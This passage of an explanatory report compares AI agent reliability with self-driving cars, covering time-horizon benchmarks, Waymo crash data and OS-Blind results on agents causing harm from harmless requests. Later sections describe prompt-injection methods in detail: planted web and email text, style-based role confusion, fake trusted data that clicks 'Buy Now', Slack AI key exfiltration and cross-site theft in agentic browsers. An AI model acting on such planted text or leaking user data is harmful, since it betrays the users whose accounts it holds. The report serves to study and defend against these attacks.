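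METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Estimates for much longer tasks therefore rest on few observations.

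METR's figures can also be used to check the simple calculation for compounding errors. If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Opus 4.6 in February, that would be about 4 hours 40 minutes, far more than the hour METR found. Its success rate falls more gradually with task length than the calculation predicts. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so length explains only part of the difficulty.

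The 50% and 80% horizons are a poor guide to tasks that need 99% success. If the chance of error were constant throughout a task, a model with the February 50% figure would have a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes. METR's method instead uses a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, and such a curve through both February figures would put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds. These extrapolations differ so much because the 50% and 80% points barely constrain the curve near 99%.

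*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on the curve's exact shape. In a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

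An 80% horizon also doesn't show whether a model is like Agent A or Agent B. The model might have an 80% chance of success on every hour-long task, or it might complete the same 80% of those tasks every time and always fail the rest. Only running the same task repeatedly can show which is true.

### From test tasks to real work

Test tasks need a result that someone can check, and much real work doesn't have one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the subtitle of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations,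 and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks that agents completed on their own in the company's research work. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

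In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He points out that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out much of the mess of real work. OpenAI's figures do look modest beside a 50% horizon of 12 hours or more.

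The comparison is loose, however. OpenAI estimated the success rates and the human working times itself, on tasks chosen by its researchers, who may well give agents harder problems as the agents improve. The figures also cover only AI research at one company, and agents could do better or worse at other work, such as answering a hotel's email. They are still better evidence about that company's work than a benchmark would be, and they show rapid improvement but a failure rate above 50%.

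### Harm from harmless requests

An agent can do a great deal of harm while completing its task, and a failed task may do none. Suppose the hotel's owner asks her agent to send a supplier a document that happens to contain the hotel's passwords. If the agent sends it, it has done exactly what she asked but has also given the supplier the passwords.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks that all start from a harmless-looking request. In 159 of them, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. The other 141 look like normal work, but carrying them out causes harm, for instance by exposing confidential data or damaging the system. These 141 are the closer match for failure without an attacker.

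Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in 57 of the 141 tasks (40%), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88 (62%). Most of the open-source agents averaged above 90%. The researchers call these figures attack success rates, although nobody needs to attack the agent in this group of tasks.

The researchers ran each agent three times on every task and counted a task as harmful if any run caused harm, so a user who runs a task once faces a lower risk. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the average rate of harm per run must lie between 13% (if every harmful task went wrong only once) and 40% (if it went wrong every time). The researchers also designed every task to contain a danger, so the results show how agents behave when a harmless request has a harmful side. They don't measure how often that happens in an ordinary working day.

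The results help explain why agents miss the danger. Agents caused harm much less often when the researchers rewrote the requests to make the malicious purpose explicit. The models' safety training tended to take effect in the first few steps or not at all, so an agent that had started on an innocent-looking task rarely stopped when the harm became clear.

Splitting the work between agents increased the rate of harm. In one system, CoAct-1, a model divides the task into parts and passes them to another model that operates the screen. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, the system caused harm in 88% of the 141 tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet alone. The second model receives only small parts of the task, each of which may look harmless.

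The same kind of harm can go unnoticed for longer in code. An agent might repair the hotel's booking form so that it accepts every date, but also let any visitor read other guests' bookings. Tests that only submit dates would pass, and a benchmark that relied on them would record a success. GAIA and τ-bench don't test the security of code that agents write, and OS-Blind's "code injection" tasks don't measure how often such code contains security flaws. To measure that rate, researchers would have to test whether the finished code is secure as well as whether it works.

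## Where does the comparison with self-driving cars hold, and where does it fail?

Zaremba and colleagues likened reliable agents to self-driving cars that drive without accidents. No car has met that standard, but robotaxis have now driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel for researchers to compare their crash rate with human drivers'.

### The driving record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

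| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which exclude freeways. They then weight the figures by where in each city the robotaxis drive, because crash rates vary widely by location. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

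The injury benchmark includes an upward adjustment because US government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such adjustment.

Waymo did most of this analysis itself, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Outsiders can check part of it, since the crash reports are public and Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. On its blog, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions, but a favourable quotation on a company's blog is weaker evidence than an independent study.

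One such study exists: *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo, but the study, like the company's own research, found a lower crash rate for driverless cars.

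Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in crash rate at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

### What the record leaves open

The cars in the IIHS study drove in limited conditions. They did not use freeways, and nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

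The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this baseline fair because it reflects how people actually drive, but they warn that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) adds that the human-driven fleet includes old cars. Some critics therefore think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

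Waymo's own figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. But there have been too few deaths to show much on their own. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece favourable to robotaxis, counts two fatal crashes in the first 220 million miles, compared with about five expected at the human rate in the IIHS study. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in seven, so judging by deaths alone, the cars might be no safer.

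Comparing Waymo with professional drivers runs into the same difficulty. A report from a Hunter College research programme and the advocacy group Open Plans warns that robotaxis may cause more serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers (Open Plans, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*). According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the report puts Waymo's rate at 1.5 times that of the for-hire fleet. One of the report's researchers, Kelly McGuinness, told Gothamist that robotaxis "just haven't driven enough" to support the claims made for them.

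Her objection also applies to the figure of 1.5, which rests on three Waymo crashes. In one of them, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, and one of those cars bumped a Waymo. City Journal points out that the report's margins of error overlap and that its sources define serious injury differently. Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare, and the same report gives rates of 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the for-hire fleet.

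### Is there a comparable rate for agents?

The benchmarks, accident reports and company figures discussed so far don't provide a comparison like Waymo's, which uses counts of crashes and miles for both its own cars and human drivers. To make one, an agent's developer would need to count tasks and harmful errors, both for its agents and for people doing the same work.

The developer can count tasks from its own logs. Harmful errors are harder to count, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for years, while a crash that deploys an airbag is obvious. The human error rate is even harder to measure, because few offices record how often someone emails the wrong person, whereas police forces have recorded crashes for decades.

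Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo warns that comparing the human rate of crashes with its own rate of crashed vehicles makes its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

Such mistakes are even easier to make with agents. If an agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 tasks of 50 tool calls each, its maker can report an error rate of 1 in 1,000 by counting tasks or 1 in 50,000 by counting tool calls. Two tasks can also differ much more than two miles of city street, since one may be a single email and the other a month of programming.

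### Severity, speed and reversibility

A car at speed can kill someone, so almost any serious driving error is dangerous. Most of an agent's errors waste a little time or money. But Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the worst software errors could be worse than a crash. He gave the example of a security flaw that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". A typical coding error does far less harm, so the comparison in severity holds best for agents that work on widely used software or sensitive data.

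Agents have more time to act than self-driving cars do. A car has to react at once to a child in the road, whereas an agent about to send an email can usually wait an hour for its user to read it. But agents can do damage faster than anyone can intervene, as in the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

Speed also affects how often an agent makes mistakes. Patel cites an estimate that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. He observes that a coding agent with the same error rate would make one much sooner because it works so quickly. An agent that did a year's work every week would make a mistake about every seven weeks.

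A programmer can often reverse an agent's change to code, unlike a death in a car crash. But some of an agent's other actions, such as disclosing a confidential file, can't be undone either.

### Limits, stops and takeovers

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. An operator can shrink it when something goes wrong. In April 2026 Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where higher-speed roads were at raised risk of flooding. It did this with weather controls and map changes while it worked on a permanent repair, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Later that spring Waymo restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones. The software update started on 16 June and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to NHTSA's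 report on that recall (2026).

A company could set similar limits for an agent, for example by letting it handle only bookings on a hotel's own website. An agent sold for use on any website has no such limits. Streets change slowly and Waymo can map them, but a website's owner can redesign it overnight, and the agent may open a page that nobody has tested it on. Karpathy calls driving "just one of thousands of things that people do" and thinks general software engineering is in some ways a much harder problem.

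Driverless cars also differ from AI agents in how they can stop. A driverless car that can't continue can usually slow down and pull over, but a stationary car can still cause harm. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must report. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down traffic jams and minor incidents.

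Self-driving cars sometimes err by continuing to drive when they should stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses because the software prioritized getting out of other vehicles' way over waiting for the bus.

An agent can stop safely before almost any tool call because, unlike a car in traffic, it isn't moving. But stopping halfway through a task can still cause harm. If a hotel agent cancels a group's old rooms and stops before booking new ones, the guests have nowhere to stay. The safe course then is to finish the job or restore the old booking, and the agent's designers have to provide for one or the other.

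People can also take over from a machine, and the car industry classifies automated cars by how much they rely on a person to do so. In a Level 2 car, such as one with Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and wears down the driver's attention, and that many drivers trust it too much. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo, needs no human supervision in the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not yet exist.

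Agents don't fit neatly into these levels. Operator was supposed to ask before each purchase, so its user could in principle do something else until it asked. That gives the user more time than a driver has, but someone who has approved 40 harmless requests may not read the 41st. IIHS is describing drivers, and office workers may not tire in the same way, though the worry is plausible. Taking over also requires working controls. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting her email and could not stop it from her phone.

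Driverless cars still rely on people. Karpathy says staff in elaborate centres assist the cars remotely, so companies have in a sense moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system works. Whether robotaxis show that a machine can work alone depends on how often staff step in.

### One fault in every copy

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in all. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles and its school bus recall covered more than 3,000, according to The Next Web (2026).

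Errors that copies of an agent share are called correlated errors, and an average failure rate doesn't show them. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one job a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If the failures are independent, about one job fails each day, and a small support team can cope. If all the copies fail in response to the same rare event, the average is the same, but nothing goes wrong for years and then 1,000 jobs fail at once.

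If the documentation page for the calendar component in the hotel's booking form were ambiguous, copies of one model working for thousands of businesses might misread it in the same way. Asking another copy to check the work would offer limited protection, because the checker could make the same mistake.

But copies of an agent do not always fail together. In the repeated desktop tests, GPT-5 often completed a task in one attempt and failed it in another. Agents built on the same model may also have different tools and permissions, so the same misreading could lead to a deleted database at one company and be harmless at another.

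A shared design also makes repairs faster. In November 2025, Waymo updated all the cars affected by the school bus fault within 13 days. It could apply its interim flood remedy immediately because it owns the whole fleet, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can likewise replace the model for every customer at once.

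A fast repair may still be incomplete. The Verge Today reports further school bus incidents after the recall. A replacement model could also introduce errors in tasks that the old one did well, and would introduce them for everyone.

### The march of nines

Karpathy uses the history of self-driving cars to argue that reliable agents will take longer than impressive demonstrations suggest. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy took a Waymo ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the technology was close. More than a decade later, he still did not consider it finished.

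His explanation is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He says each further nine takes the same amount of work as the last. But each one prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. In 1,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

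This rule of thumb comes from one engineer's experience. He gives no measurements of effort, and his own count is vague. But the rule does explain how a technology can look nearly finished for a long time. It also suggests that agents are at an early stage, because the most accurate ones in the Princeton tests succeeded about 80% of the time, short of the first nine (90%).

By comparison, human drivers are already very reliable. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver completes a five-mile trip without one about 99.998% of the time. This percentage isn't directly comparable with an agent's benchmark score, because an agent that fails a task has usually just not done the job, which is more like a robotaxi failing to reach its destination than injuring somebody. The crash rate should instead be compared with the rate at which agents cause harm, which could be low even if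 they often fail.

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy was that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already provide. Moving an agent into a new field might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of that work today's models remove, since they still make mistakes and have gaps of their own.

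Patel's other main objection was that another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car, so companies can deploy agents much more widely. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and expected faster adoption as a result.

The low cost of copying an agent addresses only part of his argument, because wide adoption doesn't make an agent reliable. Cheap testing might make it reliable, because a developer can run a coding task 10,000 times overnight in an isolated copy of the system, look at the failures, change the software and repeat the test. If the new version is worse, the developer can restore the old one in minutes. Car makers use simulators too, but they eventually have to test real cars on real streets. So each nine could take less work for an agent than for a car, even if it takes as much work as the nine before it.

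This works best where a program can recognise failure and the test resembles real conditions. No simulated mailbox contains everything that real correspondents send.

Many jobs also don't need more nines of reliability. Karpathy makes an exception for "vibe coding", casually building software by describing it to a model, where an error does little harm. A hotel owner can use an agent that is right 90% of the time to draft replies she reads before sending. Karpathy's argument applies to an agent that sends the replies without her review, and more strongly to one that changes software other people depend on.

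### Adversaries on the road

Zaremba and colleagues wrote that adversaries are "rarely present in the self-driving case". But researchers have found many ways to attack a car through its sensors. They have painted patterns on roads to mislead lane detection and sent false signals to lidar, the laser sensor that many automated vehicles use to measure distance.

Road signs are an obvious target. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently deceived a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. Later tests suggest that an attack's success on one system is a poor guide to its success on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports attacks that succeeded every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the researchers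 had expected from earlier academic work. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected.

Vehicles that use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have a newer weakness, because the model may treat words in an image as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with printed signs. The method searches for a sign's wording and appearance together, including colour, font, size and position. It tries each candidate on several images of a scene, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

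In one test, pedestrians were crossing in front of a vehicle controlled by DriveLM, a research driving system. The system did not follow a sign reading "Proceed", but it decided to drive on when the same word appeared in different colours. The attacks succeeded in up to 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, up to 72.8% of simulated drone landings and up to 87% of tests on a real robotic vehicle. These are the best results for an attacker who knew the target model's standing instructions, could query it in advance and could put the sign in view. They don't show that a Waymo would obey such a sign.

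This is prompt injection on a piece of card instead of a web page. If car makers rely more on models that read and reason about text, their cars could have the same trouble as agents in distinguishing information from instructions.

All of these attacks are researchers' demonstrations. Karpathy mentions a cruder kind of interference, in which people put traffic cones on Waymos. A cone on the bonnet can make a robotaxi stop where it is. He gives no figures, and the people who do this aim to strand the car, not to steer it into a crowd. The researchers' phrase "rarely present" seems a fair description of today's roads, though crash statistics wouldn't necessarily reveal that somebody had tampered with a sign.

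### Why distance protects cars better than agents

To attack a car through its sensors, someone has to place an object or a signal where the sensors will detect it. The attacker has to travel there with equipment, and a passer-by or the car's own cameras may record them. A sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, so attacking cars in another city means going there or finding an accomplice. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and clear the message afterwards, but someone must still place the display.

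A web page has none of these limits. Its author can be in another country, publish at almost no cost and change the wording after every failure. The text can be invisible to human visitors, and an email can be sent directly to the intended victim. If an attack works on one vehicle or agent in 100, a sign that 50 robotaxis pass each day would fool one every two days, while a page that 100,000 agents read in a day would fool 1,000.

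Attackers also have more to gain from agents than from self-driving cars. Few people benefit from making a stranger's robotaxi brake, but an agent with access to a mailbox or bank account can be used to steal private messages or money. An attacker can keep trying until an attack on one agent succeeds, and the victim may never learn of the earlier attempts.

An attacker has to be near a car to fool its sensors, but could break into the fleet operator's computers from far away. Even so, a car can do most of its work without taking instructions from strangers, and its makers can treat a misleading sign as unusual, whereas agents have to read strangers' emails and websites to do their jobs.

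## How can an outsider control what an agent reads?

An outsider can sometimes misdirect an agent just by leaving text where the agent will read it, without breaking into its software or stealing a password.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attack in which the user is innocent and the attacker has written one of the documents that the model retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that read email, in which an incoming message would make the assistant look up personal data and email it out.

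### Why a sentence on a page can compete with the user's request

In the hotel example, a sentence planted on the documentation page would reach the model in the same stream of text as the developer's request. The model needs the documentation to fix the booking form, so it can't ignore the page. It has to use the page as information without obeying any commands planted there. The software's labels, such as "user" or "tool result", are supposed to make that possible.

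Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how those labels affect a model's internal activity. They put each passage of ordinary web text under five labels: system instructions, user message, the model's own reasoning, its answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences that the label caused.

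The researchers next applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and 83% when the labels were removed. The style of the text outweighed the label when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as a user's message. The classifier again gave these passages an 85% probability of being reasoning, and only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

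Similarly, text written in the style of a user still registered as user text with a probability between 79% and 88% in three of the models, even when it was labelled as tool output. This helps explain prompt injection, because an outsider who can't change the label on a web page can still choose the style of its text.

The measurements also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the model confused the roles least and 70% where it confused them most. This correlation could have another cause, but the researchers also tested style directly, in chats where the planted text imitated a model's reasoning. Rewording that text to remove the imitated style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

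The classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, so the measurements come from models that researchers can inspect. They support David C's argument that nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, but they don't show that every future model will have the same weakness.

### Who can write to each channel?

| What the agent reads | Who can write there |
|---|---|
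| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review or place an advertisement |
| Emails and invitations | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared files | Anyone who can edit the file, or persuade a user to open or upload it |
| Images | Whoever supplies the picture, including advertisers |
| Public code repositories | The project's members; outsiders who comment on a problem or propose a change; authors of imported code |
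| Tool descriptions | The maker of the agent or the supplier of the tool |
| Stored memory | Indirectly, anyone whose text the agent has read and saved |

Sticking to reputable websites offers limited protection, because outsiders write some of what appears on them. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has no special access and can only do things like post reviews or buy advertisements. An advertiser could even target the customers of a particular bank. The researchers tested four browsing agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and showed that planted text could make agents leak passwords, post in the user's name or, in products that run inside the user's own browser, turn on the camera.

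Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nassi and others in which an attacker could use an email invitation to locate someone, extract their data and turn on a boiler.

Files can contain an outsider's text even when they are stored somewhere users consider private. Fortune (2025) reports that soon after OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent. Images can also manipulate agents that work from screenshots, because these agents read any text in the picture. Greshake and colleagues built an example with an image in 2023.

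Tool descriptions differ because they're part of the prompt from the start, so that the model knows what it can ask for. If the hotel adds a booking tool from another company, that company may write the description and, if dishonest, could include its own instructions. The user has at least chosen that company, unlike the people who send them email.

Stored memory lets an attack outlast the visit that caused it. Many agents save notes or past conversations and consult them later. Researchers at the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that text planted in memory files could affect both the current session and future ones, though results varied between systems and models. If the hotel's agent saves a planted sentence on Monday and acts on it on Friday, the developer may not connect the two events.

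### Hidden instructions and open persuasion

Some attacks rely on text that software reads but people can't see. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page could influence Bing Chat. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of seven browsers and browser assistants in early 2026. Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read page elements that the user could not see, and the other five did not.

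Hiding the text only keeps people from noticing it. The model would read the same text if it were visible, and when an agent works unattended, there may be no person to hide it from.

Other attacks are in plain view and look like normal correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as simple as direct instructions added to a Wikipedia article. According to the company, models have got better at resisting these, and the most effective real attacks now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. It cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but also asks for an employee's details and claims that the assistant has authority to submit them.

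The wording of such an email does not reveal that it is an attack, because a real colleague might send a similar one. The only way to tell them apart could be to know whether the restructuring exists. OpenAI therefore compares detecting these messages to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It likens an agent to a customer service worker who gives refunds and must expect some customers to make up complaints.

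### False data that contains no instruction

An attacker can also falsify the information an agent uses to carry out the user's instructions, without changing the instructions themselves. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one version of this, which they call agent data injection, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

They start from the premise that some of the data an agent receives deserves more trust than the rest. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and the body. An agent may rely on the address to decide whether a message matters. But the model receives all these fields as text and has to infer from the layout where each one ends.

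Suppose the hotel's developer tells her agent to act only on messages from Maria. A stranger sends an email with text in the body formatted to look like a second email, from Maria. The mail program stores this as one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two. If it does, the agent acts on the fake message because the developer's rule allows messages from Maria.

Programmers have long known about attacks that imitate the layout of data. Conventional software follows exact rules, so the imitation has to be exact. But a model interprets the layout by what is probable, and Choi and colleagues found that even an inexact imitation could mislead it.

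They express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two formulas. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text that the attacker adds to U. In ordinary prompt injection, the model responds almost as if A were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U).

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

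LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

In both cases the attacker has changed only U, so a defence that keeps A out of I may do nothing to keep A out of T.

An agent's software often gives the model a list of a web page's buttons and text, each with an identifier, to help it navigate the page. In one demonstration on a shopping site, the user asked for a summary of the product reviews, one of which the attacker had written. The model mistook part of that review for a button that would show more reviews. When the model tried to click it, the agent's software pressed "Buy Now".

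The demonstration worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on Atlas, which used random identifiers that the attacker couldn't predict. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but didn't specify which button it was about to press.

False information can also mislead an agent without imitating trusted data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank website that lists a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the site as fraudulent but still save its contents in memory, and could then supply the false number when the user later asks for the bank's. The researchers didn't carry out this fraud, but they found that Comet, Perplexity's browser, combined statements from several of their test sites when they asked what it knew about a fictional person named Alice.

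### When does an attack become costly?

An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs three conditions to hold at once:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that the attacker can influence.
- It has a way to send data out, or to act so that data gets out.

OpenAI similarly looks for a "source" through which an attacker can influence the system and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Private data makes many sinks dangerous. An agent that fetches web pages can reveal very little if it has no information about its user.

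The 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant, which Zaremba and colleagues cite as evidence that agents face adversaries, met all three conditions. The assistant answered questions by searching the messages that a user was allowed to read. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* and Willison (2024) describe a scenario in which the private data was an API key in a private channel that the user could read. The key was a secret similar to the token in the PocketOS accident.

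The untrusted content was the attacker's message in a public channel. The victim didn't have to be a member of that channel, because the assistant searched public messages anyway. The assistant's answer included a link, and if the user clicked it, the browser would send the key to the attacker's server as part of the web address.

The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing. If the assistant had searched only the private channel, it would not have found the attacker's message. If it had been unable to show links to outside websites, the key would have stayed in the chat window, where the user was entitled to see it. The attack also depended on the victim clicking the link.

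This was a demonstration, and Slack (2024) said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The company released a patch on 20 August 2024, the day the researchers published their findings. It said the attack worked only in "very limited and specific circumstances", since the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. That requirement made attacks through messages harder. But Willison describes Slack AI as also searching uploaded documents, which PromptArmor says it did not do before 14 August. If an employee uploaded a file from elsewhere, an outsider without an account might get text into the workspace.

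An attacker needs less to cause damage than to steal private information. The agent only has to read untrusted content and be able to act, as when the false button on the shopping site led to a purchase without revealing anything private.

How much an agent puts at risk also depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents installed in the user's own browser, which can use any account open there, from those on a remote computer, which start without the user's passwords. Using a remote computer protects less once the user logs in, as Geoffrey Fowler did when he gave Operator access to his grocery accounts.

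The hotel's agent meets all three conditions during an ordinary task. It can read guests' bookings, it opens a stranger's documentation page, and it can send email. It needs the documentation to fix the form and email to report to Maria.

### Browsers that carry data between websites

Browsers' same-origin policy stops one site from reading or changing another site's content, so people can fairly safely keep a bank's website open in one tab and an unfamiliar site in another. An agent in the browser may be able to read both sites, and it can type what it has read on one into a form on the other.

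Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested how seven products handle this: Atlas, Comet, Brave's Leo, Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and the AI mode in Firefox. Many of their tests concerned frames, the areas of a web page that show content from somewhere else, such as an advertisement.

The agents in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas's agent mode read frames from other sites, while those in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. Edge's agent did, however, freely read several tabs at once, even when they showed different sites. Claude for Chrome and Atlas's agent mode could also read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots.

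On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated a complete theft, in which the agent copied content from one site into a form that sent it to another. The attack worked both when the attacker's page surrounded the victim's and when it was a frame inside the victim's page. The researchers are more concerned about the attacker's page being the frame, because a malicious advertisement could take information from the page around it. Surrounding the victim's page is harder because sites with sensitive information generally restrict what they show inside other people's pages.

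The researchers used their own test websites for the demonstration on Atlas. They didn't find a working prompt injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet, which all refused to follow simple instructions on a page, but they weren't aiming to develop sophisticated attacks. They did find that all three products had access that an attacker could exploit if an injection succeeded.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not answered by the time of publication. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection is reasonable as a comment on how likely an attack is, since the study assumes that prompt injection is possible. It doesn't affect the study's main finding, which is that a successful injection can get past the browser's separation between websites, so that separation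 is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that existing products frequently broke the policy even when nobody was attacking them. An agent that moves information between sites to be helpful can therefore disclose it by accident, through the same route an attacker would use.

### A newsletter that messaged every contact

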